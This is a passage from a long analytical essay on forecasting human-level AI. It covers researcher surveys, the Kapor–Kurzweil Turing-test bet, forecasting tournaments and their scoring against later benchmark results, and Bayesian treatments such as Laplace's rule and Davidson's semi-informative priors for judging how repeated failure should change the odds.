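The largest survey of AI researchers took place in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the answers of 2,778 people who had recently published at leading conferences or in a leading journal. Grace and colleagues randomly assigned respondents to different wordings of much the same question.

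One version of the question was when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast was a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. Another version was when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, and the combined forecast for that was a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116.

The gap of 69 years between the forecasts for tasks and for occupations makes little sense, because machines that can do every task can presumably do every occupation, or very nearly. Grace and colleagues don't know what caused it. The people who answered about occupations had first estimated dates for four particular ones, including surgeon and lorry driver, and had then tried to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Perhaps picturing a real surgeon makes automation seem further off.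 Someone could therefore cite the same research community to say that human-level AI is a generation away or a century away.

The forecasts also depended on how people were asked to answer. Grace and colleagues asked half of the people for the years in which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. They gave the other half fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and asked for the chance at each one. People with settled opinions about the future should give the same forecast either way, but for the question about tasks, answers to the first form put a 50% chance 17 years away, compared with 34 years for the second.

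It is easy to lose track of the definitions. A review from April 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, cites the 69-year gap as an effect of framing, but gives Müller and Bostrom's definition of high-level machine intelligence, which asks only for typical performance in most professions, in place of the much stricter one that Grace and colleagues used. (The question put to researchers for the AAAI panel in 2025, about whether scaling up current methods would produce AGI, was different again.)

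The forecasts also changed in response to news. Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the combined forecast for tasks barely moved, from 2061 to 2060. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, it was 2047. Researchers were right to respond to evidence, but a forecast that moves 13 years in little more than one year can't have had a strong basis.

A more recent panel, surveyed in spring 2026, gave a later median date of 2050 for AGI, as Lee (2026) reports in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, regularly surveys this panel of experts and experienced forecasters. The institute defined AGI as AI that outperforms the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical work, for no more than five times what a person costs.

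### Hofstadter and other public doubters

Some of the best-known doubters gave their opinions outside surveys. Hofstadter based his remark about "the next couple of centuries" on his view that life and intelligence are "far more complex than the current singularitarians seem to believe". According to LessWrong, the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer designer Gordon Bell and the Intel co-founder Gordon Moore said in 2008 that AGI was remote. Moore's doubts are striking because he had first described the steady growth in chip power on which many optimists based their dates. In 2012 the logician Selmer Bringsjord and colleagues went further and argued that expecting AGI in less than a century was a matter of faith, with no place in science or engineering.

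These people were eminent, but mostly for other things. Moore knew more than almost anyone about making chips, but that is different from knowing how much a program could do with them. Hofstadter had at least spent decades studying analogy and thought, and he gave something close to a date. In a 2023 interview, however, he said that language models had upset some of his most basic beliefs, including the belief that machines would take hundreds of years to rival people. He said he found this terrifying.

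### Ninety-five dated predictions

Surveys show what experts believe, but most of their answers can't be checked yet. An answer of "more than 50 years" given in 2006, for example, can't be scored until 2056 unless human-level AI comes first. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, therefore looked for patterns in a large number of older predictions, some of which had already failed.

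Two researchers at Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute had searched the literature from 1950 onward and found 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI or something near it. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year. If someone gave a range, he took the middle, so Yudkowsky's January 2002 forecast of "2005 to 2020" became 2012. If they gave a year with a 50% chance, he used that year. If they predicted only a partial AI or a superintelligence, he used their date unchanged. He also marked each predictor as an expert (someone who worked in AI, software or a related field) or a non-expert, such as a journalist.

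Armstrong and Sotala found three things.

- The experts disagreed wildly. Gaps of fifty years between their dates were common.
- Predictions of about 20 years were especially popular. Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 (34%) put AI between 16 and 25 years ahead, and so did 13 of the 33 non-expert ones (39%).
- People did not tend to predict that AI would arrive just in time to save them from death, as a popular theory held. Of the 55 predictions for which Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's lifespan, only 12 fell within five years of its end.

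Twenty years is a convenient distance for a prediction because it is soon enough to make the work seem important but too far off for anyone to hold the predictor to it during their career. Experts and non-experts both preferred it, so Armstrong and Sotala suspected that both were guessing in the same way.

Psychologists who study expertise have found that people become good at judgements they make repeatedly and with quick feedback. A weather forecaster, for example, learns the next day whether it rained. Someone who predicts human-level AI makes a single judgement about a machine that has never existed, and may die before anyone can check it.

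They also distinguished progress by "grind", or hard work, from progress that needs a new insight. Managers can often estimate how long grind will take. Their example of insight was the Riemann hypothesis. They said nobody could sensibly predict when it would be proved, though its age suggested that a proof was probably not close. It was proved 14 years later, and few people would have predicted the date even a year before.

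Their strongest claim has the weakest evidence. They compared the later predictions with 15 that had already failed, and found that the two sets had very similar time spans. But a prediction could only have failed by 2012 if its date had already passed, so the failed set necessarily left out the long-range forecasts of recent decades. Fifteen cases are also very few. And even if people habitually say "in 20 years", that answer won't always be wrong, since somebody who says it every year will eventually be right.

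The collection contains only people who gave a date. It therefore excludes people like the 41% at AI@50 who said "never", and probably many who thought the question too remote to write about. Armstrong and Sotala give a good reason to be much less certain of any date, whether distant or near. If experts can't tell 20 years from 70, their confidence that AI is at least 70 years away is no more reliable than their confidence that it is 20 years away.

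### Kapor against Kurzweil

In 2002 Mitchell Kapor, who had founded the software company Lotus, bet Ray Kurzweil that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. Under the terms in *By 2029 no computer* (2002), the \$20,000 stake will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which Kapor had helped to start, if he wins, and to Kurzweil's own foundation if he loses.

Kapor pointed out that a machine would have to talk as competently as a human about any subject. People's bodies and feelings shape everything they know, and he doubted that a machine could gain such knowledge without living a human life. Kurzweil expected engineers to work out how the brain operates and copy its methods into software, on computers whose power would keep growing exponentially.

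They took unusual care over the rules. Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, sets out a contest in which three judges each hold a two-hour text conversation with the computer and with three people, which makes 24 hours of interviews. The computer and the people may all invent life stories. The computer then has to succeed in two ways:

- At least two of the three judges must decide that it is human.
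- Each judge also ranks all four from least to most human. The computer's median rank must be as high as that of at least two of the three people.

This is much harder than chatting for a few minutes. Even a program that imitated people so perfectly that the judges could only rank at random would meet the second condition only about 56% of the time. But Kurzweil's side can try several times and needs to succeed only once before the end of 2029.

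In 2014 the organisers of a contest announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed the Turing test. Agreeing would have helped Kurzweil win his bet, but he refused to claim victory and published a conversation in which the chatbot did poorly. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), he expected a long period of dubious claims. Language models later did much better. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges who chatted for five minutes with a person and with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 picked the program as the human 73% of the time. These chats were much shorter than the two hours required by Kurzweil's bet, and the judges were not experts at exposing machines.

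The bet is still open. In September 2025, the 524 forecasters on Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test in the Kurzweil/Kapor* (2020) put Kurzweil's chance of winning at 85%. Even if he wins, he will have been wrong about how a machine would learn to talk, since language models learned from text and not from a copy of the brain. Kapor's argument has fared worse, because so much of what people know from living in a body turned out to be in what they write. But he could still win the bet, because companies usually train their models to say that they are AIs and, as one respondent at AGI-09 had noticed, there isn't much reason to pay for a machine that hides its abilities.

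### A tournament that began before ChatGPT

Forecasts for a few years ahead are easier to score. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on the largest risks to humanity, with 169 participants. Some were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Others were *superforecasters*, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events, most of whom had no special knowledge of AI. By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the shorter-term questions were known. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups did equally well overall.

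They did not do so on AI. Several questions were about how well the best program would do on a *benchmark*, a standard set of test problems. The table shows the average chance each group gave to results as good as the ones that occurred.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, problems from school mathematics contests | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25.0% |
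| Score on QuALITY, questions about long passages of text | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* concludes that people underestimated AI progress, superforecasters most of all. Superforecasters usually start from how often something has happened before and adjust cautiously, which works well for elections and wars but badly when a technology starts to improve much faster than it used to.

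However, the same advances in language models were behind all four results, so anyone who underestimated those advances was likely to get every question wrong. The mistakes were therefore not independent, and a single surprise, even a large one, doesn't prove that superforecasters will always underestimate how fast AI progresses.

### Eighteen months of forecasts

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd compared a range of forecasts with what had happened in the previous 18 months. He had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and critics had accused him of believing the hype. He concluded that he had been too cautious.

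His clearest case is FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematical problems with known answers. In August 2025 he joined the institute's forecasting panel and predicted that the best AI would solve 32% of them by the end of 2026, more than most of the panel expected. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% in September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, and AI reached 53% a year before then.

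Most forecasters expected that by the end of 2026, AI would succeed 80% of the time at programming tasks that take a person three hours. It reached that level in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined \$90 billion a year by December, but they passed \$100 billion in July.

AI researchers made the worst forecast. In December 2024, more than 1,000 who had published at top conferences estimated when AI would solve a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million-dollar prize. Their median answer was about 2054, 30 years away. Less than two years later, in September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem. A proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, followed in November. Todd had put the chance of AI solving such a problem by the end of 2027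 at 7%. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, predicted the progress in mathematics, and Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. He had guessed that progress, which sped up in 2024, would slow part of the way back to its old rate, but it didn't. He had also misread low scores. On many benchmarks, AI scores grow exponentially at first, so a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%, even though it looks negligible.

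Todd chose which forecasts to discuss, and his March 2025 figures were informal. He also sounds, understandably, as if he thinks his side is winning. But the panel recorded its forecasts in advance, the scores are public, and he says his own guess about company revenue may turn out too high.

Respondents to a survey about what AI would achieve during 2025 expected human-level AI much sooner. Half expected it by 2030, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* Most had some experience of AI, generally five years or less, and they were unusually worried about it. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, their combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue, and too high on how much the public would care. Selection skewed the sample, as at AGI-09, but on the questions that could be scored, the respondents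 were more accurate than the sober forecasters of 2022 had been.

### Optimists who missed

For most of the field's history, the embarrassing misses were predictions that human-level AI would arrive too early. Besides Simon's promise for 1985 and Moravec's projection of 2010, the British mathematician I. J. Good predicted in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would exist by 2000. In 2022 the programmer Dan Luu checked the old predictions of well-known futurists and found them generally wrong, Kurzweil's included.

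Some recent optimists have also been too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had graded five prominent predictions by September 2026 and counted four as misses. The misses include Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 remark that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon outdo them, and Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The only hit was a prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad. The site picks the most prominent predictions, which are likely to be less accurate than average. Todd is less critical of the heads of AI companies, finding that what they expected in six months usually took between six and 18 months.

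*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025, struck many people as wild because in it AI takes over its own development during 2027. Two of its authors, Lifland and Kokotajlo, graded it in February 2026 and found that AI was progressing at about 65% of the speed it described. They later raised this to 75% in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). The scenario had overestimated the pace of progress, but by much less than the researchers who forecast 30 years had underestimated it.

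Sceptics have also struggled to make accurate predictions about the AI business. Luu's *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* examines the record of Zitron, a widely quoted critic of the industry. In November 2024 he described Meta as "kind of a dying company", but its revenue rose by 22% the following year. That prediction was about a company's finances, so its failure is not evidence about whether machines can think.

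### Milestones and human-level AI

None of these results shows when human-level AI will arrive. Benchmarks consist of tasks that someone has written down, usually with checkable answers, and much of a person's work is not like that. The respondent at AGI-09 who warned that a program might pass a child's exam without having a child's intelligence anticipated this problem. Programs later passed far harder exams without being capable of continual learning.

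Even the forecasters who expect the fastest progress put the decisive step in the future. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in November that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive during 2027. They mean AI so good that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up the AI. They moved their forecasts earlier after METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before.

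Some forecasts can't be checked because they don't define what they predict. The last of nine predictions in the October 2026 *State of AI Report*, which the investor Nathan Benaich publishes annually, was "AGI 2027". Benaich scores his predictions a year later, and had just rated the previous ten as two hits, five partial hits and three misses. But Lee points out that he did not define AGI in this one. The institute's panel gives 2050 as its date and uses a definition that somebody could check.

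It seems right to move the panel's date for AGI earlier, since the panel underestimated progress on benchmarks and may be underestimating progress toward AGI for the same reasons. Nobody knows how much earlier the date should be. The panel's members did not underestimate AI on every question. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected it to have no large effect on national output or employment by this point.

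## How much repeated failure should lower the odds

By 2002 researchers had been trying to build a thinking machine for 46 years, counting from the Dartmouth project of 1956, and nobody had succeeded. Many doubters took this as a reason to expect more failure, and Loosemore counted it as evidence for his theory about complexity. The record is evidence, but how far it should lower anyone's expectations depends on what they expected beforehand and on some assumptions that people who cite it rarely state.

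### Empty drawers

Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, asked students to imagine looking for a letter. There is an 80% chance that an assistant put it in a desk with eight drawers, and if he did, it is equally likely to be in any of them. As the searcher opens one empty drawer after another, the chance that the letter is in the desk at all goes down, but the chance that it is in the next drawer goes up.

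The same reasoning applies to AI if decades take the place of drawers. Suppose that somebody in 1956 saw an 80% chance of human-level AI within a hundred years, spread evenly over the ten decades, so that each decade had an 8% chance. Call the starting chance $L_0$ and the number of decades $n$. After $i$ decades without success, the chance that AI will still arrive within the hundred years is

$$L_i = \frac{L_0\,(n-i)}{n - i L_0}$$

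and the chance that it will arrive in the very next decade is

$$S_i = \frac{L_0}{n - i L_0}$$

After five empty decades these come to

$$L_5 = \frac{0.8 \times 5}{10 - 4} \approx 0.67 \qquad S_5 = \frac{0.8}{10 - 4} \approx 0.13$$

Fifty years of failure have cut the chance of eventual success only modestly, from 80% to 67%. They have also raised the chance of success in the next decade from 8% to 13%, because the remaining probability is spread over fewer decades.

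Only 12 of the 61 students that Falk and her colleagues tested realised that one chance falls while the other rises, and nobody who had to give numbers got them all right. Most kept one of the probabilities fixed. Some, determined not to be fooled, treated the drawers like coin tosses, which they had learned in statistics courses are independent. But finding one drawer empty does change the odds for the next.

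The problem gets easier if the desk has ten drawers, two of them locked, and the letter is certainly in one of the ten. After four empty drawers, six remain, of which the searcher can open four, so the chance of finding the letter is 4 in 6 and the chance that it is in the next drawer is 1 in 6. A third of a new group of 54 students solved this version, but none of them could then solve an equivalent problem about waiting for a bus.

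A geneticist who told Falk and colleagues about his morning had better instincts. His dean had said he might phone between ten and eleven. The geneticist was putting bottles of flies to sleep to examine them, and if he was interrupted, they would wake up and escape. As the hour passed, he thought the call less and less likely, but he grew more and more nervous about starting another bottle.

The short-term chance rises only if the searcher never opens the same drawer twice. If the searcher keeps forgetting which drawers were empty, both chances fall. With ten unlocked drawers and an 80% chance at the start that the letter is in one of them, five failed attempts lower that chance to 70%, and the chance of finding the letter at the next attempt falls from 8% to 7%. For AI, it therefore matters whether researchers used the failed decades to rule things out. Cyc's failure was useful in this way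 because it gave everyone a good reason not to repeat the project. A searcher can also open the right drawer and overlook the letter, which is roughly what happened with neural networks while computers were too slow for them.

It can make sense to keep trying even as the chance of eventual success falls. In *Never-ending Search for Innovation*, Benkert and Letina (2024) modelled a researcher who can choose among several projects, at most one of which will work. They showed that if the search is worth starting, it is best to continue until it succeeds, even though it may never succeed. So the fact that sensible people keep working on a problem doesn't show that they are close to solving it.

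### The rule of succession

The drawer calculation needs a deadline, and nobody knows of one for AI. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found a rule that doesn't need one when he asked how sure a person could be that the sun would rise tomorrow, knowing only that it had always risen before. Applied to AI, it assumes that every year has the same chance of success, $p$, and that at the start every value of $p$ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The chance of $n$ failures in a row, averaged over all those values, is

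$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^n \, dp = \frac{1}{n+1}$$

To get the chance of $m$ more failures after the first $n$, divide the chance of $n+m$ failures by the chance of $n$:

$$\frac{1/(n+m+1)}{1/(n+1)} = \frac{n+1}{n+m+1}$$

In 2002, $n$ was 46. Someone who used this rule and knew nothing about AI except its record of failure would have put the chance of failure in all of the next 24 years at 47/71, or 66%, which leaves a 34% chance of success by 2026.

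The record is strong evidence against high values of $p$ but very weak evidence against low ones. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon made this point in 2012, in a passage reprinted with an online transcript of the chapter by Falk and colleagues. If the chance of success had been 10% a year, the probability of 56 straight years of failure would have been only 0.3%. At 1% a year it would have been 57%, and at one in a million, nearly 100%. So the record favours one in a million over one in a hundred by less than two to one, although the two forecasts differ by a factor of ten thousand.

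Laplace's rule has an obvious fault, which is that its odds depend on an arbitrary choice of how long a trial lasts. Davidson examined this problem in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a 2021 report for the funder Open Philanthropy. With one-year trials, the rule gives a 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% in the first ten. The ten-year chance rises to more than 99% with one-month trials and drops to 83% with two-year trials.

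Once many trials have failed, the unit of time used to count them makes little difference to forecasts. If each month counts as a trial, the chance of success between 2002 and 2026 is still 34%. As the unit shrinks, the chance of $t$ more years of failure after $T$ years of failure approaches $T/(T+t)$, which is Scott Alexander's rule of thumb. Sevilla and Erdil (2022) suggested a modified rule for events spread over time in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*.

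Fallenstein and Mennen (2013), in *Predicting AGI*, used a family of formulas that includes this one to estimate when researchers will have a clear idea of how much work remains. In a passage quoted in *New Paper*, by MIRI (formerly the Singularity Institute), they compared this to predicting when a plane will start taxiing to the runway rather than when it will take off. Finney's no-path claim was in effect that the plane had not begun to taxi. After 46 years without a path, the simple formula above gives an even chance that the wait for one will last at least another 46 years, and about an 18% chance that it will end within ten.

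### Starting from a lower chance

Davidson kept Laplace's method but replaced the 50% chance in the first year with a smaller one, $1/N$. The chance of $m$ more failures after $n$ then becomes

$$\frac{N+n-1}{N+n+m-1}$$

Setting $N$ to 2 gives Laplace's rule again. The table compares the chance of success within 24 years as estimated in 1956, before any failures, and in 2002.

| Chance of success in the first year | Within 24 years, asked in 1956 | Within 24 years, asked in 2002 |
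|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 96% | 34% |
| 1 in 50 | 33% | 20% |
| 1 in 100 | 20% | 14% |
| 1 in 300 | 7.4% | 6.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.3% | 2.2% |

Forty-six years of failure should greatly lower the odds for the person in the top row but barely change them for the person in the bottom row. Someone who put the chance at 2% in 2002 could not have got that number from the record. They must have thought from the beginning that the problem would probably take many centuries, and they would need a separate reason for thinking so. Davidson reached the same conclusion about forecasts for 2036.

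How much failure lowers the odds also depends on how confident the forecaster is in the first estimate. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) describes this confidence as a number of imaginary successes that the forecaster adds to the record before counting real trials. With one imaginary success, as the table assumes, a first estimate of 1 in 100 falls to 1 in 200 after a hundred failures. With ten, which represents much greater confidence, it falls only to 1 in 110.

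Davidson looked to the history of other difficult projects for a sensible first estimate. He listed 11 ambitious technologies and scientific advances that researchers achieved, and half of them took 75 years or more. Notable mathematical conjectures had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved each year. For AI, he settled on a central figure of 1 in 300 a year and considered anything from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 reasonable. He described all the evidence for these numbers as weak. For example, his list of successes leaves out the projects that failed, although he tried to allow for that.

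The conjectures also show how assuming a steady chance can go wrong. At 1 in 170 a year, a hundred conjectures should produce about 0.3 solutions in six months. By djbinder's count, 32 of the hundred most-discussed open problems were solved in the six months to December 2026. Differences between the two lists of problems could not explain a factor of a hundred. Mathematicians had acquired a new method, and their long record without it was a poor guide to what would happen with it.

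Davidson tried to allow for changes of this kind by counting effort instead of years. In one version, a trial was a 1% increase in the total amount of AI research done so far. In another, it was a 1% increase in the computing power used to build the largest system. Because both were growing quickly, many more trials would take place by 2036. He was estimating when AGI would arrive, which he defined as programs that can do virtually any intellectual task as well as any person and at no greater cost.

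| What counts as a trial | Central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|
| A year | 4% |
| A 1% increase in research | 8% |
| A 1% increase in computing power | 15% |

The starting date matters too. Someone who thinks computers were too slow for a real attempt before 2000 shouldn't count the earlier years as failures. With the higher estimates for the first trial and for the growth of research, moving the start from 1956 to 2000 raised Davidson's result from 15% to 25%.

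Davidson's overall estimate was 8%, and he found anything from 1% to 18% plausible. He deliberately limited the evidence to what somebody isolated since 1956 would know if they received only a yearly report on how much effort researchers had made and whether they had succeeded. That person would not have heard about GPT-3. Some of the inputs are also out of date. Davidson cautiously assumed that the most expensive training run by 2036 would use \$100 million of computing, but Sam Altman said that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, cost more than that to train. So 8% was a reasonable starting estimate in 2021, but a forecast made in 2026 needs to include newer inputs and the evidence Davidson's method excludes.

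### If success may be impossible

All these calculations assume that somebody will succeed eventually if people keep trying. A person who takes Penrose or Landgrebe and Smith seriously would want to allow for the chance, $q$, that no program can ever do it. If success is impossible, $n$ failures are certain. If it is possible, Laplace's rule gives them a probability of $1/(n+1)$. After $n$ failures, the chance that success is impossible has therefore risen to

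$$\frac{q}{q + (1-q)/(n+1)}$$

Suppose that $q$ was 10% in 1956. After 46 failed years it is

$$\frac{0.1}{0.1 + 0.9/47} \approx 0.84$$

This looks like a powerful argument for "never". But anyone who counts the same period as five failed decades gets

$$\frac{0.1}{0.1 + 0.9/6} = 0.40$$

and anyone who counts 552 failed months gets 98%. With a small enough unit, an afternoon of failure would be enough to make almost anything look impossible.

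The trouble again comes from the 50% chance on the first trial. A person who counts in years has assumed that AI, if it was possible, had an even chance of arriving in the first year. Naturally they are astonished when it doesn't, and impossibility starts to look like the best explanation. With a first-year chance of 1 in 300, the probability of 46 failures is 299/345, or 87%, even if success is possible. The 10% then rises only to

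$$\frac{0.1}{0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.87} \approx 0.11$$

Counting in months instead of years doesn't change this result, provided the chance for the first month is about a twelfth of the chance for the first year.

Davidson did the same calculation starting from a 20% chance that AGI was impossible and counting failures up to 2020. That chance rose to 21% for someone who had put the odds of success in the first year at 1 in 1,000, to 29% for 1 in 100, and to 67% for 1 in 10. People who expected AI almost at once therefore have the most reason to conclude that it is impossible, while those who always thought it would take centuries have learned very little from the failures so far.

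### The price of being sure

A *scoring rule* grades a stated probability once the outcome is known. Under the *logarithmic* rule, which I. J. Good proposed in 1952, a forecaster's score is the natural logarithm of the probability they assigned to what happened. The best score is 0, for a forecaster who was certain and right, and all other scores are negative.

| Forecast | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't |
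|---|---|---|
| 30% | −1.20 | −0.36 |
| 1% | −4.61 | −0.01 |
| 0% | minus infinity | 0 |

If an event has a true chance $p$ and the forecast is $f$, the average score over many such events is

$$p \ln f + (1-p)\ln(1-f)$$

This is highest when $f$ equals $p$, so forecasters can't improve their average by exaggerating or by hedging. It also shows when extreme confidence pays. Compare a sceptic who always says 1% with somebody who always says 30%. The sceptic does better by 0.35 each time nothing happens and worse by 3.40 each time something does, so a single surprise cancels the gains from almost ten correct dismissals. The sceptic has the better average only if

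$$p < \frac{\ln(0.99/0.7)}{\ln(0.99/0.7) + \ln(0.3/0.01)} \approx 0.092$$

that is, if the true chance is below about 9%. The exact threshold depends on the rule. Under the quadratic rule, which squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, it would be 15.5%. The logarithmic rule is harsher on people who are nearly certain and wrong, such as the superforecasters who gave AI a 2.3% chance of Olympiad gold.

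A single result is very weak evidence of who is the better judge. Someone who in 2002 gave human-level AI a 1% chance of arriving by 2026 now scores better than someone who used Laplace's rule and said 34%, but even if the true chance had been 34%, it would have failed to arrive about two times in three.

No evidence can raise a forecast of exactly zero, because in Bayesian reasoning evidence multiplies the odds, and zero multiplied by anything is still zero. Somebody who begins with odds of one in a million would reach roughly even odds after twenty independent pieces of evidence, each twice as likely if human-level AI is coming as if it isn't, since together they multiply the odds by $2^{20}$, or about a million. Somebody who began at zero would have to go on believing that human-level AI was impossible even after it had been built. The statistician Dennis Lindley called the advice to avoid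 such certainty Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland to "think it possible you may be mistaken".

That advice applies to arguments from principle as well. A sound proof makes its conclusion certain, but readers can seldom be certain that a proof is sound or that it applies to the question at hand. Van Rooij and colleagues published a theorem, and it took another specialist to notice that it didn't apply to human behaviour in particular.

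### How to weigh a prediction of failure

Armstrong and Sotala recommend restating a prediction so that observation could test it, and then looking for the unstated assumptions on which the two sides differ. For a prediction that AI will fail, this means asking four questions.

1. **Which claim is it?** An argument for one claim often turns up in support of another. Armstrong and Sotala's example is Bruce Edmonds, who used a mathematical theorem to argue that no intelligence can do better than average in every possible situation. This sounds like an impossibility claim about AI, but it would allow a program to outdo every human being in every situation that a human being will ever meet.
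2. **What is supposed to cause the failure?** "It has always failed before" does not name a cause. The table of first-year chances shows how little the record can do without one.
3. **What does it predict that its rivals don't?** Fifty years of failure were about as likely on Loosemore's theory as on its rivals, so they did little to support it.
4. **What would change its author's mind?** An author who names a result in advance has taken a risk, and deserves some credit if the result doesn't appear.

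Leitl's forecast of June 2002 does well on most of these. It was a delay claim, and it gave a cause, that the hardware for evolving a mind would not exist before 2040. It also made a distinctive prediction, that no other approach would get far in the meantime. Neural networks trained on ordinary chips have since gone very far, so his reason no longer supports expecting a delay until 2040, though the date itself has not been proved wrong.

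Sometimes nothing would change the author's mind, and this isn't always stubbornness. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that the dispute over whether AGI will transform society is largely philosophical. They find that the two camps, which they call "transformationalists" and "skeptics", disagree less about the technology than about history and how technology changes. They trace the dispute to three questions whose proposed answers are, in their view, "not liable to scientific proof".

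One question is whether anything that isn't alive can be intelligent, and whether people could tell if it were. Evidence can't settle this for someone who defines intelligence as biological, because no performance would count. As with Searle's room, though, evidence can still show what work a program can do.

Forecasters also have to choose how much of the past to extrapolate from, and how far ahead. Kurzweil's trend starts just after the Big Bang. The economist Daron Acemoglu, one of the sceptics, refused to look more than ten years ahead. No experiment could show which of them chose correctly. The probability calculations have the same weakness, because their results depend largely on someone's decisions about when the trials began and which earlier inventions resemble AI.

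The remaining question is whether technology will go on improving exponentially, improve steadily or stagnate. Kurzweil has argued about this for years with Theodore Modis, a forecaster who supplied much of his data. Modis believes that growth of every kind eventually levels off in an S-shaped curve, such as

$$y = \frac{K}{1 + e^{-rt}}$$

where $K$ is the ceiling and $r$ sets the speed. While $y$ is far below $K$, this is almost the same as the exponential curve $Ke^{rt}$. Even when growth has reached 5% of its ceiling, the two curves differ by only 5%, which is easily lost in the errors of measurement. Two people can therefore agree on every data point so far and expect completely different futures.

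But Fisher and Severini go too far here, because evidence does eventually distinguish between the curves. In 2005 Modis fitted one of them to the growth of the internet and expected use to level off at about 72% of the population. In the United States use has reached about 92%, which showed that the forecast was wrong, but too late for anyone who had relied on it.

They also point out that belief in AGI can help bring it about. If enough powerful companies and governments think it is inevitable, they will compete to build it first. Likewise, a doubter who persuades investors that a project will fail may help to make it fail.
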